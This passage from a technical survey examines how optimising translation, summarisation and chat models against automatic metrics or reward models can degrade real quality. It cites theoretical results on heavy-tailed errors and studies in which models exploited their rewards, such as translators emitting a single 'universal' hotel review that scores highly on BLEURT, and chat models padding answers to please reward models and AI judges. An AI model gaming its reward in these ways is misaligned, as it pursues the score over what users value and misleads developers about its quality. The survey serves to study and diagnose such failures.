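Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps *a* + *c* positive, so raising the threshold always improves the outputs. If *a* + *c* were negative, optimisation would make outputs worse. But score and quality would then be negatively correlated from the start, so an ordinary agreement study would reveal the problem before any optimisation.

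### Errors with heavy tails

Quality stalls or falls only if the simple case changes, for example in how the errors are distributed. A heavy-tailed distribution produces many more extreme values than a normal distribution, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

If a metric's errors are normally distributed, a huge error is so improbable that an extremely high score is likely due in part to high quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, such a score is more likely due to a single enormous error, and it provides almost no information about quality.

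El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the effect of selecting outputs by an imperfect score when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are independent. With exponentially distributed errors, a borderline case, expected quality rises as selection becomes stricter and then stays level. With errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, expected quality rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average of unselected outputs.

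Even a high initial correlation between score and quality gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of outputs can be counterproductive. Picking the best of 16 keeps only about 6%. But if both quality and error follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top outputs approaches 1 as selection tightens, so the score becomes more reliable.

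*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result without requiring quality to have an upper limit. It assumes that error is independent of quality, that quality has a finite average, and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Under these assumptions, expected quality returns to its ordinary average as the required score rises. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since the outputs end up no worse than they would have been without optimisation.

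Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard. Developers who train on a reward model often subtract a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by producing a few rare, enormously overrated outputs slightly more often. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but training might not find it. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty allows quality to grow without limit.

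The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed scores. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from another language model were roughly normal. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors were light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on quality, because other experiments have found that quality falls as developers optimise harder for a reward model's score.

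BERTScore cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, so no output can receive an enormous reward, and the loophole in the KL penalty does not apply. But this limit gives no protection in best-of-n selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that only the ranking of the candidates matters there. Compressing a heavy-tailed score into a narrow range leaves the same output ranked first.

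### Errors that are larger for bad outputs

Even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful if their spread depends on quality. Gui and colleagues study this case with quality confined to fixed limits. As *n* grows, the selected answer's expected quality approaches the level at which errors vary most, because the highest scores come from that level. If that level is below average, best-of-n selection eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

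This could easily happen to the telephone company. Correct answers to a billing question are much alike, so their similarity scores might be close together. Wrong answers could range from irrelevant ones to a near copy of the staff answer with the wrong date. Most would score low, but with enough candidates, one of the near copies might outscore every correct answer.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this situation for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary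 more, accuracy first rises with *n* and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly:

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n\* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n\* is about 3,000. The formula is a first approximation and gives values that are too low. In the first case, the expected maxima are equal at about 27 answers of each kind. Still, the two cases indicate how much a small difference in spread can move the turning point.

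Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one more than half the time. Agreement studies measure something close to this, but it doesn't determine accuracy at large *n*, so a metric can do well in them and still fail there. Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as *n* grows.

When the error in a score depends on true quality, selecting hard on that score can do much worse than return expected quality to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet expected quality falls without limit as selection tightens. This happens because the tail of the error gets heavier as quality gets worse. A developer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect this change in the tail.

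### Scores that omit something users value

A score can also do harm without random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies scores that include only some of the things people value.

Suppose the telephone company's customers value two things in an answer, similarity to what staff would write (*x*) and brevity (*y*), and that their satisfaction is *x* + *y*. The two compete, because the apologies and account pointers in staff answers take up space. To represent this, let neither be negative and let x² + y² be at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of the same form, with four attributes, to represent the limited attention of people using a recommendation system. The company scores only similarity, and its assistant starts out brief:

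| Similarity (the score) | Brevity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the assistant covers more of what staff would cover, and its answers get only slightly longer. Beyond 7.1, each extra point of similarity reduces brevity by more than a point. By the end the score has risen fivefold, but customers are less satisfied than when training began. An agreement study on answers from the first three rows would have found that satisfaction rises with similarity, so the company would have had good evidence for its metric.

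The general result assumes, among other things, that increasing any attribute raises both people's satisfaction and the use of some limited resource. If optimisation settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which satisfaction is certain to fall below any given level. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the achievable outcomes that maintain any given level of satisfaction must form a bounded set. This means that no attribute can grow or shrink indefinitely without lowering satisfaction or making the outcome unachievable. In the table, brevity cannot go below zero, which limits how far satisfaction can fall.

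Omitting a quality from a score is harmless if that quality doesn't compete with what the score rewards. Correct spelling, for instance, takes up no extra space, so a similarity score that ignored spelling would give the assistant no reason to spell worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, such as by comparing only answers of the same length. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but in the example this would block all progress, because the assistant cannot increase similarity without losing brevity. It would help only if some answers could improve without getting longer. The second remedy is to revise the score regularly so that it includes whatever people currently care about most relative to the resources it requires. In the example, the company would have to start rewarding brevity once similarity reached 7.1.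 This works only if the model changes slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

### Does every measure fail once it becomes a target?

The normal case is a counterexample to Strathern's wording if a good measure is one that leads to better outputs. Her wording is more accurate under a narrower definition, in which a good measure must distinguish between the outputs people have selected, because the correlation falls towards zero.

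*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, proves that if a score is within ε of the true value for every option, the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose the company's score is always within 5 points of an answer's true quality. The best possible answer then scores at most 5 points below its quality. The highest-scoring answer scores at least as high, and its own quality is at most 5 points below its score, so it is at most 10 points worse than the best. The limit must hold for every answer the assistant could give, including strange ones that appear only under optimisation, so small errors on a test set do not establish the guarantee.

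*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising almost any proxy that people could specify. But it proves that some imperfect proxy will improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law".

With reinforcement learning, the effect of a scoring error also depends on the model at the start of training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that misjudging an output has little effect over a fixed period of training if the model is unlikely enough to produce it. Some errors even help. An assistant that mostly writes polite, generic answers can get stuck on them if an accurate score gives them middling rewards, and underrating those answers would push it towards better ones sooner. The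 proofs cover a simplified model with a single question and exact updates, though experiments with real language models support some of the implications. If the results hold more generally, a metric that was safe for training one model may be harmful for another.

### Which conditions a developer can check

The highest-scoring outputs are more informative than the correlation over all outputs, although that correlation is easiest to measure. When *n* is 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, and outputs in that 1% have little influence on the overall correlation.

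Gui and colleagues propose comparing the average quality of the top-scoring outputs with the average over all outputs. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all involving writing code, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than answers in general. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. They then chose a limit on the number of candidates using half of the data and tested it on the other half. In those six combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 candidates.

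The check was not clearly better than ordinary ranking accuracy, which predicted almost as well where a limit would help. The check also relied on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. To apply it to user satisfaction, the telephone company would need customers' opinions on many top-scoring answers and on a random sample for comparison.

Developers can study the tail of the score distribution without human feedback. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail's shape with the Hill estimator, a standard statistical method that uses only the most extreme values. But excellent outputs and large errors can produce the same distribution of scores. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a different measure based only on the spread of the top scores predicted trouble less accurately than guessing.

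Omitted attributes are easier to check, but only once somebody has thought of them. The company can measure how long its answers are, and how often they contain the detail a customer asked for, both before and after training. To test whether length itself affects customers' preferences, it can lengthen some answers without adding information and ask customers which version they prefer.

No finite sample can prove that errors are small everywhere or that there is no heavy tail. For example, a defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores would affect about 1.6% of best-of-16 selections, so a company that tested with 16 candidates would probably miss it. With 1,000 candidates, the same defect would affect 63% of selections.

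## Translation and summarisation systems trained on a metric

Machine translation and summarisation have the longest record of experiments in which researchers train a system to raise a metric. In many of these experiments, people also judged the outputs. Most of the judges were paid raters, so the results are only indirect evidence about user satisfaction.

### Google's translator and an early news summariser

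*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google trained a neural network for Google Translate in two stages. In the first, the network learned to predict the next piece of text in human translations. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for producing whole sentences that shared words with the reference translation. BLEU has some undesirable properties on single sentences, so the engineers used a similar metric they called GLEU. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall, computed from the runs of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference.

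For English-to-French translation, the second stage raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages scored 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and their average score went from 4.46 to 4.44. For English-to-German translation, single models gained about 0.4 BLEU points on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data.

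The engineers offer three explanations for the French result: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match perceived quality. By their figures, Google's network before the second stage scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than an older phrase-based system, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, the second stage should have raised the average rating by roughly 0.14. The rating did not rise, although a gain that small could have been missed by chance. The engineers doubted that the second stage improved real quality and left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

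*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) reported a clearer failure on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It compared a model trained to imitate reference summaries, one trained with ROUGE as the reward, and one trained on both objectives. For 100 articles, five raters judged each summary. The ROUGE-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but raters found its summaries the least readable. They rated the mixed model's summaries highest for both readability and relevance, and that model still scored higher on ROUGE than the imitation-only model.

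The first result is overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the summaries were less readable than those from a version not trained on ROUGE. A likely cause is that ROUGE does not measure fluency. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reanalysed the human ratings from this experiment and found that a language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well.

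*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the ROUGE-only version out of its comparisons because of its poor readability. The paper's own system uses reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences of the article to rewrite. Raters judged its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier system, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the reward.

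### When training on ROUGE also improved ratings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation*, found that ROUGE and human ratings can rise together. Their method takes a summary the model has written and hides 40% of its tokens. The model fills the gaps in up to 64 ways, and training favours the fillings with higher ROUGE scores. A second part of the objective keeps training the model on the reference summaries to stop it drifting from them.

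In Chen and colleagues' experiments on summarising dialogues, ROUGE-1 rose from 53.09 to 54.27. Raters scored the summaries −1, 0 or 1, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.63. BERTScore, which the training did not optimise, also rose slightly. The ratings cover 50 dialogues with three raters each, so chance may account for some of their rise. When Chen and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE to train a model that writes questions about a text, ratings barely moved. Grammar stayed at 2.91 out of 3 and correctness at 2.71, which left little room for improvement.

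Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, ran a broader comparison, training each model on a single metric and penalising it for moving far from its starting point. For news summaries, raters preferred models trained first to imitate reference summaries and then on a metric over models trained only to imitate. Models trained only on a metric did not beat the imitation-only models. Across five tasks, most of them not summarisation, human ratings usually agreed with the metrics. But on two of the five, raters preferred imitation alone to imitation followed by a standard reinforcement learning method, although the metrics ranked them the other way round. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that the models had exploited flaws that only the raters noticed.

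In each of the successful cases, something besides the metric kept the model close to human writing. This probably matters more than the choice between BLEU and ROUGE. The best evidence is the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, because they changed the objective within one system. Comparisons across the papers are weaker evidence because the models from 2022 and 2023 had already learned fluent language from large text collections before they were rewarded for ROUGE, which may also have made their writing harder to degrade.

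### Training translators on one metric at a time

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, made the most direct comparison of metrics as training objectives. They trained standard translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET or UniTE, and tracked all the metrics during training. UniTE resembles COMET, while BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it.

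Their method, minimum risk training, works on several candidate translations of one sentence. Let *x* be the original sentence, *y*\* the reference and *y*ᵢ a candidate. The loss Δ is low when the metric scores the candidate highly. The risk is the average loss, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each candidate:

Risk = Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x) × Δ(yᵢ, y\*)

Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and their losses are 0.4 and 0.2. The risk is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34. If training evens out the probabilities, the risk falls to 0.30. The method needs only a metric score for each finished sentence, so it works even with metrics that are not differentiable. Yan and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the model's most probable outputs, to find 12 candidates for each sentence.

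The table gives some of the English-to-German results at the point where the optimised metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a score dropped below zero.

| Metric optimised | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.70% | +0.69% | +0.71% | +4.61% |
| COMET | −14.79% | −3.01% | +1.65% | +13.38% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107.48% | +14.96% | −435.00% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −176.84% | −79.78% | −574.39% |

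Optimising BLEU changed nothing, probably because the researchers had already used BLEU to choose the version they started from.

A translation model trained to maximise BLEURT produced the same clumsy German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, whatever they were about, praising the hotel's location and helpful staff twice. It produced a version that differs by one capital letter another 386 times, so the two versions made up over a third of the output. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference. Training on BARTScore also led to universal translations, and the most frequent output from German to English was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

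The German result required both that the translator could produce the hotel review and that BLEURT scored it too highly. This fits the theoretical result of Shang and colleagues that a scoring error does little harm if the model is very unlikely to produce the wrongly scored output. Here the translator could easily produce a hotel review because its training data contained many of them, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's high score for the review has a similar cause, since its developers built its training data partly from translation data.

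BERTScore did not collapse in any of the six translation directions. Optimising it from English to German left the other metrics stable or slightly higher. The largest loss on BLEU was 1.84%, from Finnish to English. A plausible reason for the lack of collapse is that BERTScore matches individual tokens, so a hotel review cannot match references about politics, football and the weather.

The test was also mild. BERTScore rose by only 0.12% to 0.88% and peaked within 50 to 300 training steps, whereas BLEURT took 5,750 steps to peak for English-to-German translation. Beam search tends to find very similar candidates, so the models may never have produced the kinds of output that exploit BERTScore's known weaknesses. No human raters judged the translations. Yan and colleagues looked for problems by comparing metrics, and they acknowledge that this cannot expose a flaw that all the metrics share.

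They also tested two ways to prevent the collapse. One was to mix minimum risk training with ordinary training on the references. With 40% or 60% of the weight on BLEURT, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. The other was to optimise BLEURT together with a second metric. They checked for repeated translations with entropy, a measure of variety that cannot exceed 11.55 bits for 3,003 sentences. The translator trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Adding either BERTScore or COMET restored the full 11.55. BERTScore can therefore help prevent collapse when combined with another metric, even if optimising it alone achieves little.

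### Why raters accepted a translator trained on BLEURT

Two years earlier, Shu, Yoo and Ha had trained translation models on BLEURT and concluded that the translations improved (*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, 2021). Their method generates ten candidate translations of each sentence, then makes the one with the highest BLEURT score more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. BLEURT rose from 0.167 to 0.195 for German to English and from 0.154 to 0.202 for Japanese to English. BLEU fell by 1.3 points for German and 8 points for Japanese.

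The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Shu and colleagues tested only translation into English, where Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse. For example, optimising BLEURT lowered BLEU by 7% but raised COMET by 12% from Chinese to English, whereas it lowered BLEU by 97% from English to Chinese. BLEURT may be more reliable on English because its developers had more ratings of English text, but neither paper tests this. The papers also used different versions of BLEURT, but that cannot explain why one version failed in some directions and not in others.

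The evidence that the translations improved is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Raters compared the BLEURT-trained translator with the original on 50 sentences in each of three language pairs. On adequacy, meaning how well the translation conveys the content, the trained version won 24% of comparisons and lost 22%, a difference of about three sentences. On fluency it won and lost equally often. It did better on coverage, meaning how completely it translates the source, winning 23% and losing 17%. For translations from Japanese, where BLEU fell furthest, it lost slightly more often than it won on adequacy.

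A translation system that Shu and colleagues trained on a version of BLEU also beat the original on adequacy, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 16%. In direct comparisons between the two trained systems, the one trained on BLEURT had a small lead. The raters did not need to know the source language and judged mainly against the reference translation, which is also what BLEURT scores against, so they could have agreed with the metric more than bilingual readers would. The study is therefore good evidence that training on BLEURT need not ruin a translation system, but not that it makes one much better.

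### Picking the best of many translations

Developers can also optimise for a metric without any training, through best-of-n selection. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 candidate translations of each sentence with five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. They selected among the candidates with CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET.

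Selecting from many candidates improved translation from English to Japanese. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages, and the smallest model's average rating rose from 45.7 with one candidate to 62.2 with 1,024. The largest model's rose from 69.4 to 74.6, slightly above the 73.5 for human reference translations. BLEU and chrF, a metric that counts overlapping runs of characters, did not predict this improvement. Their scores, averaged over the widely spoken languages in the study, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

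The same procedure often went wrong in translation from English into Icelandic, a language the models handled poorly. In one example, a single candidate was in bad Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 switched to Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text does convey most of the English original, so CometKiwi seems to have scored the meaning without penalising the wrong language, which a reader in Iceland would be unlikely to overlook. The other neural metrics, including those that use a reference, also kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but BLEU and chrF dropped significantly for every model except the largest.

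An overlap metric such as chrF can be the only metric that detects a real drop in quality in one language, yet fall in another language where quality has not dropped. A developer who sees COMET rise and chrF fall cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

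The main experiments use minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates 20 translations of a sentence, a metric scores each one using the others as references, and the system outputs the one with the best average score. The table shows the effect on English-to-Chinese translation with the model Tower-v2-7B. The first row is the ordinary method, which takes the most probable next token at each step.

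| Translations chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Every metric in the table except BLEU was highest for the translations chosen using that metric. Choosing by COMET raised COMET by more than a point, which would normally suggest that people prefer the new translations, but it also lowered chrF by 3.5 points. Because of that drop, the gain in COMET needs confirmation from elsewhere. The translations didn't necessarily get worse, since Tan and colleagues found better ratings alongside lower overlap.

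Pombal and colleagues found that evaluating with a different metric from the one used to choose the outputs, as is usually advised, helps less than developers might hope, because neural metrics have similar designs and are trained on similar data. When they examined individual sentences, they found that choosing by BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing by COMET did. Compared with human ratings of Chinese translations, COMET overstated the quality of a system that had used COMET to choose its outputs.

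Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. Models trained on examples selected with CometKiwi beat those trained on a random selection on every metric, including BLEU and chrF, so the improvement was probably real. But each metric still tended to give higher scores to the model trained on data selected with it, which made it hard to tell which selection was best.

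In a well-known case from the 2024 WMT contest, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on CometKiwi and Google's neural metric MetricX, not on COMET. A developer who had followed the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric would therefore still have overestimated this system.

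### Correcting the inflated scores

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It relies on the fact that COMET normally has a fairly regular relationship with other metrics, which interference disturbs. Take a system that used COMET to choose its outputs:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a small statistical model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
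3. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If a translation scores unusually high on COMET but not on the other metrics, its predicted score will be lower. The procedure needs no human ratings, but it can remove only part of the distortion because the other metrics may be inflated too.

The MintAdjust correction made almost no difference overall on the 2024 contest data. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely the confidence that one system was better than another, based on each metric's scores, matched the confidence based on human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Over all pairs that included Tower-v2, MintAdjust reached 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest rivals, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MintAdjust reached 0.685 and COMET 0.678. These scores are much lower,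 so the metrics were less reliable in the comparisons that decide which system is best. MetricX alone did slightly worse than COMET in both sets of comparisons.

Some other configurations of MintAdjust did better, and the best reached 0.866 over all pairs. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 18 that Pombal and colleagues measured against the same human ratings. The improvement is unlikely to be all luck, because predicting COMET only from metrics that use a reference gave the best result with each of the three sets of training translations. Ratings from a later contest would be a fairer test.

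## Chat models trained on BERTScore and BLEU

Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another because they must keep its meaning. A request for advice or a short story has many good answers, and most of them look little like any single reference. Rewarding a chat model for resembling a reference therefore seems likely to fail. BERTScore ought to be safer than BLEU or ROUGE because it gives credit for synonyms. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), models exploited their rewards much less once researchers replaced word-overlap metrics with metrics that compare meaning. But two studies from 2025 that used BERTScore to train chat models had opposite results.

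### How GRPO turns scores into training

Both studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program scores each of them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, r̄ the group's average and *s* its standard deviation, the strength and direction of the push is the answer's advantage:

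Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Suppose the telephone company's assistant writes four answers to an old question, and their BERTScores are 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90. The average is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.023, so the advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. Training strongly favours the fourth answer and discourages the rest.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains the main difference between GRPO and PPO, an older method. PPO needs a second model to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. Developers usually also limit the size of each update and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

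Because of the division by *s*, only relative differences within the group matter. Scores of 0.858, 0.859, 0.859 and 0.864 would give the same advantages as those above. Rescaling BERTScore for readability therefore has no effect when it is the only reward. But if four answers are about equally good, trivial differences in wording can affect training as much as real differences in quality would. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

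GRPO compares only answers that the same model wrote to the same question. Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may be poorly suited to this kind of comparison.

### BERTScore as the reward for two small chat models

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Alibaba, the Chinese company behind these models, had already trained both to follow instructions. The new training used about 29,500 prompts with reference answers from three collections:

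- ELI5 consists of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
- Alpaca pairs instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model.
- LongForm pairs human-written documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on four rewards: BERTScore, ROUGE-L, a general reward model that needs no reference, and PrefBERT, their own small reward model. They had trained PrefBERT on 19,000 examples to predict how highly people would rate an answer compared with a reference.

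GPT-4 then rated answers to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5, with access to the reference for each. Four of the authors rated the larger models' answers to 150 of these prompts on the same scale. The last two columns of the table cover only the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Reward | Judge, 1.5 billion | Judge, 3 billion | Human raters | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
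| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

After training on BERTScore, the share of the smaller model's answers that scored at least 4 fell from 38.9% to 6.5%, though no human rated the smaller models. Its average score fell most on the Reddit questions, from 3.61 to 2.34, and by about 0.4 on each of the other two collections. Li and colleagues note that many Reddit answers are casual and some may be wrong, so the model may have learned to imitate poor reference answers.

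For the larger model, BERTScore rose by 0.25 during training. Li and colleagues call this a minimal change, but it would be large for raw BERTScores, which have a narrow range. The judge's average fell by 0.10 and the human average barely moved, so this is a fairly direct example of a BERTScore gain that people did not notice. Li and colleagues don't report how BERTScore changed for the smaller model, so it is unclear whether that model's decline accompanied a rising score.

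The raters found the larger model's answers generic after training on BERTScore. When a prompt asked it to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, it defined each term instead. Li and colleagues suspect that BERTScore gave too weak a training signal. Small differences in score alone would not make the signal weak, because GRPO enlarges them. More likely, the differences contained little information about which answer was better.

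The human ratings are too uncertain to show whether BERTScore training slightly helped or slightly hurt the larger model. Its average rating fell from 3.31 to 2.95 on Reddit questions, stayed at 3.3 on LongForm and rose from 3.2 to 3.3 on Alpaca. The sample had 50 prompts from each collection, and the simple average of these figures falls from 3.27 before training to 3.18 after, whereas the table shows a small gain.

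The ratings reported for PrefBERT also contain an error. The overall average is 3.36, but the averages on the three collections are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5, and an overall average cannot be lower than all the averages it combines.

The raters had also designed PrefBERT, so they had a stake in the result. They hid the models' names but may still have recognized the models by their formatting. The PrefBERT-trained model used formatting such as headings and lists in 81% of its answers, compared with 24% for the BERTScore-trained model.

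One of the paper's examples raises further doubt about how much accuracy counted. Asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the starting model described a film actor, and the PrefBERT-trained model described a technology entrepreneur. The paper's commentary praises the second answer for its depth and narrative structure but does not address which description is true.

### Long answers that the AI judge liked and people didn't

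Training on the general reward model produced the largest gap between the AI judge and the human raters. The judge's score for the larger model rose from 3.59 to 3.99, while the human average fell from 3.21 to 2.55. The average answer grew from 194 to 710 words, and by the 60th training step the model was already reaching its 1,024-token limit.

The raters disliked these answers because they were wordy and often incomplete despite their length. AI judges tend to give long answers higher scores, so the judge probably made the same error as the reward model. A developer who relied on the judge would have considered this the best of the small models, though users might well have liked it less than the model they already had. The drop of 0.66 is too large to come only from the problems with the human averages.

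Developers can counteract this tendency. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a penalty for answer length from the reward when training a chat model with GRPO.

### How often BLEU agrees with users' choices

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about reference-based rewards. Yapei Chang is an author of both papers. Before training any models, the researchers checked how well BLEU predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Unlike paid annotators, these users had asked the questions themselves.

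The researchers had several language models write reference answers to 889 questions, then checked whether the answer with the higher score was the one the user had picked. The test excluded ties, so guessing would match the user's choice half the time.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
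| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model, and BLEU comes close to either figure. When each metric used one reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a tiny Qwen model, which was worse than always picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest that they were too long, at 4.5 times the length of the answers on average. The extra phrases match nothing in either answer, which makes the difference between the answers harder to detect.

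BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two answers can express the same result in different ways. It worked in one example where a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer had the same language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 billion, and both matches raised its BLEU score.

### Training on BLEU and BERTScore

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a GRPO reward. They drew 50,000 prompts from a public training set and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote almost half of the references in the full set, and language models wrote the rest.

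The Qwen models in this experiment were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. The Llama model first received a little chat training because it could not handle chat prompts without it. The table shows averages over four benchmarks of users' questions and similar prompts, all judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
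| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
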